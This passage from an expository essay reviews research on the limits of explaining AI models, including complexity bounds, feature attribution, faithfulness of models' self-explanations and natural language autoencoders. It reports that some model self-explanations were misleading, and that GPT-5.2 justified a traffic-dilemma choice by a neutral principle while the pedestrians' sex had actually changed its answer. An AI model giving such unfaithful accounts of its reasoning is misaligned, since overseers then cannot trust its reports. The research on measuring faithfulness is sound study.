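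The best form for an explanation also depends on what it describes. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict a neural network's decisions about wines or mushrooms from six attributes, over 27,600 trials in all. Each person saw weights showing the importance of each attribute, a tree of if-then rules, or both. Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes contributed mostly separately, while rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the pattern was less simple. A tree can express an interaction because its test of one attribute can depend on the result for another. But people predicted less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, while having to recall the weights did not reduce accuracy. With either form, people found it harder to work out which attribute to change to reverse a decision than to predict the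 decision.

People in these studies worked from a description, but Popowski and colleagues gave 1,250 people only examples. Each person saw a social media feed ranked by one of 25 hidden methods, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts would rank higher. Accuracy averaged 85% when the idea behind the method came readily to mind, formed a single concept, and the person and the program applied it in the same way. It averaged 54% for all the other methods, compared with 50% for guessing.

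The complexity of a ranking method made little difference to how well people could predict it. They did well when GPT-4o, a large language model, ranked posts by how factual they sounded, and badly when a simple program ranked them by their share of commas. They also did badly when a method ranked posts by writing quality or by its reverse, depending on whether a post had more than the median number of likes. That rule is only a two-way interaction and fits in one sentence. Unlike Halford's participants, who knew which variables mattered, these people had to discover them. Stating the rule would probably have helped, though Popowski and colleagues didn't test this, because the people who worked out exactly what their method did went on to predict it with 97.5% accuracy.

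About 8% of participants scored 80% or more on their predictions despite having a largely or entirely wrong idea of the method, often because the features they were watching were correlated with the right one. For instance, posts with many likes tend to have many retweets too.

People can predict the output of a program with billions of weights if it computes something they already have a concept for, such as toxicity or writing quality. Schwartz's top-quark network is harder to predict because physicists don't yet have a concept that sorts the particles as well as the network does.

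## Does every true result have a short description?

Physicists may one day find a concept that sorts particles as well as Schwartz's network does. It's also possible that no such concept exists, because no description much shorter than the network can sort them equally well. Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise way to ask which is true.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is very low. For two million coin tosses written as 0s and 1s, the shortest program almost certainly has to store more or less the whole string and print it.

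The shortest program for an object may be longer in one programming language than in another. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, repeats the standard argument that this hardly matters for large objects. A program can translate one language into the other, so switching languages adds at most the length of that translator. That length is the same whether the object's shortest program has a thousand bits or a trillion.

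Finding a short program for an object shows that its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Showing that the complexity is high is much harder, because no general method can compute it. The physicists' failure to find a short description of the quark network therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

### Counting the short programs

Most objects have no short description. This is easy to show by counting, although it is hard to show that a particular object has none. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 programs of at most ten bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one in 500 of the strings can have a program that is at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. The same limit holds for strings of any length. For programs at least 20 bits shorter, the fraction is below one in 500,000.

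This also applies to rules like the one for the stairwell lamp. The table of answers for n switches has 2ⁿ entries of one bit each, so three switches allow 256 rules and twenty allow 2 to the power of 1,048,576. There are far fewer short programs than rules, so a typical rule takes about 2ⁿ bits to describe.

To turn bits into English, one needs to know how much information a word carries. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) gives an average of 5.3 bits per word across several languages. The best language models of 2018 needed about 4.6 bits per word for one collection of English texts and 6.0 for another, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018). At six bits per word, a typical rule comes to the following length:

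| Switches | Bits | English words | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 170 | A long paragraph |
| 20 | 1 million | 175,000 | A long novel |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 179 million | 1,800 books of 100,000 words |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 183 billion | 1.8 million books, a large library |
| 50 | 1,100 trillion | 188 trillion | 1.9 billion books, far more than any library holds |

Packing more information into each word barely helps. Doubling the bits per word halves the length, but so would removing one switch.

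Some true results have no short description. Suppose someone tosses a coin for every setting of forty switches to decide whether that setting lights a lamp. The list of settings that light it is such a result. But people rarely want to know about lamps like that. The rule "the lamp is on when an odd number of switches is up" takes twelve words for any number of switches. The counting argument shows that rules with such short descriptions are extremely rare among all possible rules. It doesn't show how common they are among the rules found in nature or learned by trained networks.

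### A simpler explanation must differ somewhere

Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to set a limit on explanations of AI models. He treats a model as a function f, and an explanation as an interpretable function g that approximates f. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. He states in his Complexity Gap Theorem that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, the explanation must give a different output from the model on at least one input.

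Suppose the simpler explanation g agreed with the model f on every input. Then f and g would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition and is easy to overinterpret, since a single disagreement is enough to satisfy it. Suppose an electrician wires a lamp to twenty switches by the odd-number rule but reverses the lamp for one setting picked at random. An exact description has to identify that setting, which takes about 20 more bits, or three or four words. The plain rule is simpler but wrong for one of the 1,048,576 settings. The theorem doesn't establish how much people lose by accepting such approximate explanations.

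The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest possible program, not with the network that engineers built. A network might use a million weights to compute the odd-number rule, yet twelve words would explain its behaviour perfectly. Rao writes that nobody can perfectly explain a model with anything simpler than the model itself, which is true if "the model" means the function but not if it means the weights.

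### Performance, faithfulness and length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take into account how well the AI performs. Their main result is an inequality. Leaving out some small terms, it is:

**E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[length of e_X] ≥ E[C(Y | X)]**

X is an input, such as a question, and Y is the right output for it. E stands for the average over the inputs and outputs that occur where people use the AI, which Suzuki and Wang call its environment. The other quantities are:

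- **Log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(Y | X):** Q(Y | X) is the probability that the AI gives the right output. The formula is Shannon's, so the log-perplexity is zero if the AI is certain to be right and grows as the right output becomes less likely. Lower is better.
- **Explanation length:** e_X is a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to X. Suzuki and Wang require that a fixed program can read it and calculate the AI's probability for every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. The length is in bits.
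- **Conditional complexity, C(Y | X):** This is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output when given the input. It is large when no short program leads from the question to the answer.

The small terms are a constant and the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The inequality holds because a good AI and a short explanation of it would together give a short description of the right output, Y. A program could read the explanation, work out the AI's probabilities and use them to build a code in which likely outputs have short codewords. The codeword for Y would then take about −log₂ Q(Y | X) bits. The explanation and the codeword together describe Y, so together they can't be shorter than Y's shortest description.

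Suppose the task is to print the whole table for one particular coin-toss lamp with twenty switches. The correct output has a complexity of about 1,048,576 bits. An AI that has memorised the table has a log-perplexity of zero, but a completely faithful explanation of it must contain the table. An AI that guesses every entry has a log-perplexity of 1,048,576 bits and a one-line explanation, "it tosses a coin each time". If the AI has memorised the first half of the table and guesses the rest, the log-perplexity and the explanation are each about half a million bits.

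Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be fairly short, without defining what people can interpret, and they support this with figures on reading. A person reading 238 words per minute, day and night, gets through about four billion bits of text in a year. A small language model with seven billion weights, at eight bits each, has 56 billion bits, so reading it would take fourteen years.

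In most applications, people can't simplify the environment and don't want a worse AI or an unreadable explanation. Suzuki and Wang therefore recommend that researchers give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. They also recommend that rules for governing AI assume explanations will always be incomplete.

The inequality supports this advice less than it may seem to. A program can always produce an output by printing it, so C(Y | X) is never much larger than the length of the output. In Yampolskiy's loan example the output is a yes or a no, which is one bit, so the inequality sets almost no minimum length for the explanation. For a one-page answer, the minimum is at most about a page. It is large only when the task covers many answers together, as with the lamp's table, and those answers have no common pattern that would shorten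 their description.

Some of the complexity may also be chance. If someone tossed new coins for the lamp before every question, no AI could do better than guess. One line would still explain the guessing AI completely, but under the inequality its guessing would count as poor performance.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that no short program can write good text, because nobody managed it before large language models. The inequality is a theorem, but they have not shown that the tasks people care about are complex enough for it to matter.

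### Is some knowledge impossible to write down?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes the stronger claim that some knowledge cannot be written down at any length. Its example is Cook Ding, a master ox carver in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. The best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the thickness and wear of the blade, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle fibres, the force of the hand and the individual ox. The best value of each depends on all the others, and they keep changing as the blade moves.

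Cheng calls this continuous coupling. He thinks skills are hard to put into words because they are continuous and IF-THEN rules are discrete, so adding more rules never helps. He thinks Polanyi's readers have wrongly blamed the number of details. But he isn't consistent, because he also grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe any phenomenon and says that writing it is impossible in practice, which makes length the obstacle.

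Cheng applies the idea to large language models with a proof by contradiction. He assumes that a set of human-readable rules completely describes such a model's behaviour, and argues that the rules would then be equivalent to an expert system. Engineers built expert systems in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as IF-THEN rules. These programs were much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist, and that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

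But a language model's code and weights are already a finite written set of rules. Together with any random numbers the model uses, they determine everything it does, so they aren't weaker than the model. Suzuki and Wang count them as a completely faithful explanation that is far too long to read. Cheng could correctly reply that billions of numbers are not human-readable, but that is a different problem from being unable to write the rules down.

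The argument therefore assumes that any readable set of rules would be no better than an old expert system. Specialists and engineers didn't manage to write good enough rules by hand, but much longer rules, or rules that a program extracts from a trained network, might still work. Even rules that captured only some of a model's abilities could be valuable.

Researchers have also found exact rules for networks with continuous inputs. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network in which information flows only forwards is equal, on every input, to a tree of IF-THEN rules. For example, a unit that adds two numbers and subtracts one becomes "if x + y is greater than 1, output x + y − 1; otherwise output 0". Because this rule contains a formula, it covers every case, even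 though both numbers vary continuously and act together. The rules in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) likewise combine many inputs at once.

The difficulty with these trees is their size. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1,100 trillion. The tree needs a separate branch for each one that can occur. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) gives another exact written form for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If a transformer calculates with limited precision, its behaviour can be translated into sentences of formal logic, with an added expression that means "for at least half of the positions in the text".

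Cook Ding's skill can also be written down, at least approximately. Rao considers smooth functions, in which small changes to the input make only small changes to the output. If the best cut behaves like this, someone could divide the range of each condition into steps and write down the best cut for every combination. With seven conditions and ten steps for each, the manual would have ten million entries. With a hundred steps for each, it would be more accurate and have 100 trillion. Continuous coupling makes the manual very long but not impossible, though it might not help an apprentice who is actually cutting.

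Cheng's remaining argument is that decades of effort failed to produce short rules for what experts do. That failure is evidence that some expert knowledge doesn't compress well, though there may be a shorter form that nobody has found.

### Why many useful results are short

Much of physics fits on a few pages even though it describes systems with enormous numbers of parts. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, explain why with a model of particles that hop along a row of sites. In each time step, a particle can stay put or move up to three sites to the left or right, so the model has seven parameters, one for each option. An observer who counts the particles at every site after one step can work out all seven. After many steps, the counts depend almost entirely on three combinations of the parameters, which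 determine how fast the particles change in number, drift and spread out.

Suppose one kind of particle stays put half the time and otherwise moves one site to the left or right. Another kind stays put 80% of the time and has a 5% chance each of moving one site left, one site right, two sites left or two sites right. After one step, half of the first kind have moved but only a fifth of the second. After 200 steps, both kinds have spread into nearly the same bell-shaped curve, with a standard deviation of ten sites. Predicting the curve requires knowing how fast the particles spread, but not which moves they make. Machta and colleagues similarly point out that measuring diffusion does not reveal the angle between the bonds in a water molecule, and that predicting the diffusion does not require knowing that angle.

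They call a combination of parameters "stiff" if changing it clearly changes a model's predictions and "sloppy" if changing it makes almost no difference. To compare combinations, they use Fisher information, which measures how easily an observer could detect a change in a parameter from the data. In models of radioactive decay, of signalling inside cells and of a neural network, they found that a few combinations matter a great deal and each one after that matters less than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Measuring some of the sloppiest combinations would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest.

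Very different systems can also have the same stiff combinations. Machta and colleagues simulated a magnet as a grid of 64 by 64 tiny magnets that point up or down and influence their neighbours, with 13 parameters in all. When they looked at fewer and fewer of the tiny magnets, only two combinations stayed important: how far the temperature was from the critical point, where the magnet loses its magnetism, and the strength of the outside magnetic field. Near the critical point, the same statistics also describe the fluctuations in a fluid about to separate into liquid and gas. Physicists call this universality, and it allows one short theory to cover many materials.

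Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, suggest that people can understand the world because complicated small-scale processes contain simple large-scale theories. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, review a method that finds such theories by removing the parameter combinations that matter least. When applied to models of biological systems and power networks, the method produced much smaller models that matched the ones experienced scientists had devised.

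There is some evidence of the same thing in machine learning. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments that tracked the predictions of many different networks as they learned to classify small photographs. The networks had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, but 50 dimensions captured 98% of the differences between their predictions. Mao and colleagues think the task and the data cause this, since the networks are flexible enough to learn even random labels. Real images, text and sounds have a few strong patterns and many weak ones.

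This finding suggests that the networks learn in similar ways, but it doesn't mean that 50 numbers are enough to describe what they learn. Each of the 50 dimensions is a pattern of predictions across the whole set of photographs.

The physics examples are also limited, because neither the hopping model nor the magnet was sloppy when Machta and colleagues observed it in full detail. The hopping model became sloppy only after many steps, and the magnet only when they ignored most of the grid. A result about a system's large-scale behaviour is therefore a good candidate for a short description, but a result that depends on the exact state of every part is not.

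The known laws of physics are also a biased sample, because people could only discover laws short enough for them to find. A machine doesn't have the same restriction, so its results may compress less well than those in textbooks. Whether long mathematical proofs compress is a separate question.

### Short in which language?

Some results are short in one language and long in another. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, call the extra length of descriptions in ordinary language the translation gap. Ordinary language has short expressions for things that people often need to say. Different things are common in a specialised subject, so the short expressions don't match the cases that occur most often there. If p is how often each case occurs in the subject and q is how often ordinary language leads one to expect it, the gap in bits is the average of log₂(p/q) over the cases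 that occur.

Their example is the colour of bananas. Most bananas in pictures are yellow, but people rarely say "yellow banana" because listeners already assume the colour. Suppose 15 out of 16 bananas in a set of photographs are yellow and the rest are green, but people mention the two colours equally often. A code that suits speech uses one bit for each banana. A code that suits the photographs needs only about 0.34 bits on average, so the translation gap is about 0.66 bits per banana.

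Ordinary language can make up for this by leaving out details. "A cat on a sofa" is short because it fits countless pictures. Wagner and colleagues prove that once a description has to settle enough details, ordinary language can't be shorter than a formal language that suits the subject, provided the formal language isn't too wasteful. At the extreme, picking out one image from all possible colour images of 250 by 250 pixels takes 1.5 million bits. With an alphabet of 32 characters, that is at least 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, normal English would need five times as many. But most of these images are meaningless noise, and people want to describe only a small fraction of them.

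The translation gap recurs with every item only if the language stays the same. Chess players learn a notation once and then write "Nf3" instead of "the knight moves to the third square of the sixth column". Defining a notation adds a fixed length to a text, as a translator between two programming languages does to a program, and a long enough text saves more than that by using the notation. New definitions also make reading harder. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, newly defined concepts slowed people down.

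A new word can't shorten the description of a result that has no pattern. Someone could give the table of a coin-toss lamp a three-letter name, but a reader would still need the whole table to know what the name meant.

A short description may also exist that a person can't use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that Kolmogorov complexity assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure, epiplexity, of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks random. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but an observer who can't search through vast numbers of programs will find no pattern in it.

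Memorising the digits of pi poses a similar problem. Suzuki and Wang cite a world record of 70,000 digits. A program of a few lines can print all of them, but the record holder still had to learn the digits because nobody can run that program in their head.

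## What is lost when a simpler explanation replaces the full result?

An exact description of a typical coin-toss lamp with twenty switches takes about 175,000 English words. If the reader can accept one wrong entry in ten, about 93,000 words are enough. Rate-distortion theory, another part of Shannon's work, gives the exact terms of this trade. Someone first chooses a measure of error, called the distortion, and the largest average error D they can accept. The rate R(D) is the smallest number of bits per item that keeps the error within that limit. For fair coin tosses, with the share of wrong entries as the distortion, it is:

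**R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)**

| Entries that may be wrong | Bits per entry | English words for twenty switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 175,000 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 161,000 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 93,000 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 33,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The obvious way to keep errors to 10% is to send 80% of the entries and let the reader guess the rest, which takes 0.8 bits per entry. The sender and reader can use fewer bits by agreeing beforehand on a long list of tables, chosen so that nearly every possible table matches at least one of them in at least 90% of its entries. The sender then sends only the number of the closest table, but the reader no longer knows which entries are more likely to be wrong.

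Tolerating errors saves far more words when the result has a pattern. If a lamp follows the odd-number rule except at a random 1% of its settings, listing the exceptions takes about 14,000 words. A reader who can accept a 1% error rate needs only the twelve-word rule, whereas the same tolerance shortens the coin-toss table by less than a tenth.

Which of two simpler explanations is more accurate depends on which errors matter. For example, a stairwell lamp with three switches is on when an odd number of them are up. If a message gives the positions of the first two switches, a reader who guesses the third will get 2.5 right on average but can't tell whether the lamp is on. A message that says only that an odd number of switches are up is half as long and tells the reader that the lamp is on, but each switch is still as likely to be up as down.

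### What a summary cannot give back

By the data-processing inequality, a reader who sees only a summary of a record can't learn more about the record than the summary contains, however clever the reader is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) applies this to descriptions in words. One of its examples is an insurer's table of how the claims from each year have grown. A reader given only the summary "loss development was adverse" knows that the growth was bad but can't answer any question about the figures themselves.

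If a question has m possible answers and a summary leaves η bits of uncertainty about the right one, the reader's chance of error is at least (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1). With 1,025 possible answers and six bits of uncertainty, that minimum is 5/10, so any reader is wrong at least half the time. The minimum is the same whatever the size of the reader's brain, or of a model that does the reading.

Vandeventer and his co-authors, who work at a company that builds an alternative to language models for numerical data, conclude that language is unsuited to such decisions. The inequality doesn't support that conclusion, because it only limits what a reader can recover from a particular summary, and the insurer could print the whole table instead. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that this works for small records. They object that large ones don't fit into a model's input, but that is a problem with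 the length of the text. The inequality also assumes that the reader has no other source, whereas someone who remembers last year's table can fill some of the gaps.

In an older experiment, people described wines and others tried to match the descriptions to the samples. The matches were often little better than chance, even among experienced tasters. One possible explanation is that the describers had already lost what distinguished the wines, but the result would look the same if the describers and matchers meant different things by "earthy".

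### Omissions that help

Scientists leave details out of their explanations on purpose, and several philosophers think this makes the explanations better. Boyle's law holds that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure if the temperature stays the same. The textbook explanation treats the molecules as infinitely small, so they never collide, although real molecules collide constantly. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) argues that this falsehood is harmless because the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. On his account, a good explanation contains just enough about the causes to imply the thing explained, or make it very likely. Denying the collisions also helps to communicate that they don't matter, which a reader might not have guessed.

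The virial equation describes gases more accurately than the ideal gas law. It corrects for the forces between molecules, and physicists can make it as precise as they like by adding terms. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that it hasn't replaced the simpler law because people assume that everything in an explanation is relevant, so terms that make no difference mislead them. She makes a similar point about a drop of water breaking away from a tap. Even someone who could calculate every detail of its changing shape would not learn from the calculation that gravity is negligible at the breaking point, or that other liquids form the same shape there.

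The full calculation contains all the information about the drop, but the reader would have to search through it to find the pattern. The simple model makes that search unnecessary without adding information about the drop, so it is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

The argument about machines depends partly on whether only creatures with small memories need such models. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik argues that the models are valuable because the world is complicated and limited minds do better with simple patterns. Elgin thinks this understates their value. She argues that models extend what people can grasp, as calculus does, and nobody regards calculus as a crutch that a better physicist could do without. If she is right, the ideal gas model might be useful even to a machine that tracks every molecule.

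Potochnik goes further than Strevens by allowing an explanation to ignore even a cause that made a difference, if the scientist isn't asking about it. In a later paper, *Abandoning Veritism*, she adds that false assumptions help because they are false, since an accurate account of the complications would obscure the pattern. Other philosophers reply that the truths an explanation conveys do the explaining, and the falsehoods only help people reach those truths. Both sides accept that what is left out has to suit the explanation's purpose.

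### When is a simplification harmless?

These arguments suggest a test for whether a simplification is harmless for a given question. Every full case that fits the simplified description must have the same answer, to the precision the question requires. For the stairwell lamp, "two switches are up" is enough to tell whether the light is on, but not how to set the switches back.

Biologists often assume that a population is infinitely large. This removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is when some animals happen to leave more young than others. If a tenth of a population has a variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring, the infinite model predicts that the variant will spread, and in a population of a million it almost certainly will.

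Now suppose the variant has just arisen in a single animal. The infinite model still predicts that it will spread. In a real population, chance usually eliminates a single copy within a few generations, and the standard approximation gives it only about a 2% probability of taking over. The assumption and the biology are the same in both cases, but the second question depends on chance, which the model leaves out.

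The test also helps apply Suzuki and Wang's advice to explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. For example, the chess coach's remark about the undefended king is harmless for a player deciding where to look for an attack, but not for one deciding whether to give up the queen.

To apply the test, a person has to know what the simplification omits, or at least be able to vary it and see whether the answer changes. Physicists can do this with the ideal gas law because they know that it ignores the attraction between molecules and that it becomes inaccurate at low temperatures and high pressures. People given an explanation of a neural network often have no comparable list of what it omits.

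### Explanations that must be wrong

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong", meaning explanations that engineers produce by building a second, simpler model to imitate the first. Like the simpler explanations in Rao's theorem, the imitation must disagree with the original somewhere, since otherwise people could use it instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a defendant or patient can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

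An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but misdescribe how the model works. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this may be a mistake. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. That imitation might be good enough to estimate how scores differ between groups. But a defendant who used it to find out whether his score would change if he were white and everything else stayed the same would get the wrong answer.

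Some explanations leave out so much that they fit almost any answer. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's decision. In an example Rudin reproduces, the map explaining why a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why the same picture shows a flute. She would call most such outputs "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

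Rudin's remedy is to build a model that people can read from the start. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person, and Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well. She says that simple models usually match complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared facts, and that she had never met a high-stakes case that required an unreadable model. Nothing needs to be lost when a simple model performs as well, but this remedy doesn't help with a result like Schwartz's top-quark network, which still outperforms the simple quantities that physicists have extracted from it.

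Sullivan, in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, so an explanation isn't defective merely because it is partly false. It should instead be judged by whether its falsehoods work like the ones in the gas model. She finds that leading methods fail this test too, including those that list how much each input contributed to an output.

### Two inputs and a missing rule

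The smallest example of what such a list can miss has two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a rule called exclusive-or. This is the stairwell lamp's rule with two switches instead of three, so knowing one input doesn't help predict the output.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a popular way to divide credit among inputs. The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose the output is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the output is 1. Before either input is known, the expected output is 0.5. Learning that the first is 1 leaves it at 0.5, and learning that the second is 0 raises it to 1. The second input gets all the credit in this order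 and the first gets it all in the other, so each gets 0.25 on average.

| First input | Second input | Output | Credit to the first | Credit to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A person who receives only the first row would probably conclude that each input raised the output by 0.25, independently of the other. That is true of a different program, which starts at 0.5, adds 0.5 if the first input is 1 and subtracts 0.5 if the second is 1. For inputs of 1 and 0, it also outputs 1, with Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.25. But flipping both inputs leaves the exclusive-or output at 1 and changes the other program's output to 0.

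As with the lamp, the whole rule would have fit in one short sentence. The explanation loses content because it treats the output as a sum of separate contributions.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of failure is widespread. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties. The contributions must add up to the difference between the output and its average, as they do here (0.25 + 0.25 = 1 − 0.5). And if a model only adds up separate effects, each input must get the credit for its own effect. Two widely used methods, SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using these contributions to predict the effect of a small change to an input isn't guaranteed to beat random guessing.

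A model with a single input shows why. Suppose a lender's program scores people only by income, and an applicant scores 0.7 where the average is 0.5. Her income must then contribute +0.2, the difference between her score and the average, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. An engineer could also change that contribution without changing the score of anyone like her, by changing the scores of people with very different incomes and so moving the average.

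The theorem is about guarantees across all flexible models, so the methods might still work on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and his co-authors trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets to test whether the methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only small changes near the case in question sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

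Users can answer such questions with more work, by changing the inputs and running the model again. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a user wants to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect such a shift over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Rerunning the model can therefore recover information that the list of contributions leaves out.

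Summaries that credit groups of inputs might also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting inputs one by one fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that crediting groups can succeed. For exclusive-or, giving the whole 0.5 to the pair would show the reader that the two inputs work together, though it wouldn't state the rule.

### How well do explanations predict a model?

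A language model can also explain its own answer in ordinary sentences. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign, and recorded their answers and explanations. They then changed one or two facts, using real cases from the same data, to make 7,000 pairs of questions, and had five other language models predict the new answer with and without the explanation.

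The score is the share of the possible improvement in observers' accuracy that the explanations achieve. If observers are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and their explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that the models have some access to their own reasons.

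So the explanations carry information, but most of the observers' mistakes remained. Some of those mistakes may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each question. Even an observer who understood the model perfectly would therefore predict some answers wrongly. The observers were also programs, so the scores don't show how much the explanations would help a person.

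Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In the income-prediction task, explanations were highly misleading more often when the changed fact was education or occupation than when it was race or sex. Mayne and his co-authors think this is mostly because the models have trouble expressing how they use the most relevant facts, rather than because they are hiding a social bias.

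GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, gave a misleading explanation of its choice in an imagined traffic dilemma. A car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The pedestrians' sex had changed the answer, but the explanation left this out, and nobody could have learned it from the first case alone.

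## Can a model's internal concepts be translated or taught?

GPT-5.2's account of the traffic dilemma was more output from the same model, and it left out what had changed the answer. Researchers can instead try to translate a model's activation vectors directly. One older tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits each vector into a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list learned in training. People or other programs then have to work out what each direction means and label it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. A natural language autoencoder describes the vector in ordinary English, without a fixed list of directions.

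### From a vector to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. It uses three copies of one language model:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation vector at one token.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction with the vector inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
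3. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the vector or the original text, and produces a new vector.
4. A program measures the squared distance between the two vectors. Training adjusts the reconstructor to shrink that distance and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make it small.

Training doesn't require anyone to supply the correct description, which nobody knows. But the score doesn't require the text to be readable either, and in some early runs the verbalizer drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at that point in the text. This kept the descriptions in English, but it also means that they started out as guesses about the text, made by a model that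 had never seen the vector.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

**FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance of the original vectors from their mean)**

A reconstructor would score 0 if it always produced the mean vector and 1 if it rebuilt every vector exactly. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

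It is tempting to read 0.7 as 70% of the meaning. Suppose, though, that vectors have only two numbers, that their mean is (0, 0), and that the vector to be translated is (3, 4). Its squared distance from the mean is 9 + 16 = 25. If the reconstructor returns (0, 4), the squared error is 9 and the score for this vector is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. If it returns (3, 1), the error is also 9 and the score is also 0.64. One description has lost the first number completely and the other has lost most of the second. If the first number determines whether the model answers yes or no, and the second reflects the style of the text, the two translations are of very different value. (The real method also scales all vectors to the same length, which this example leaves out.)

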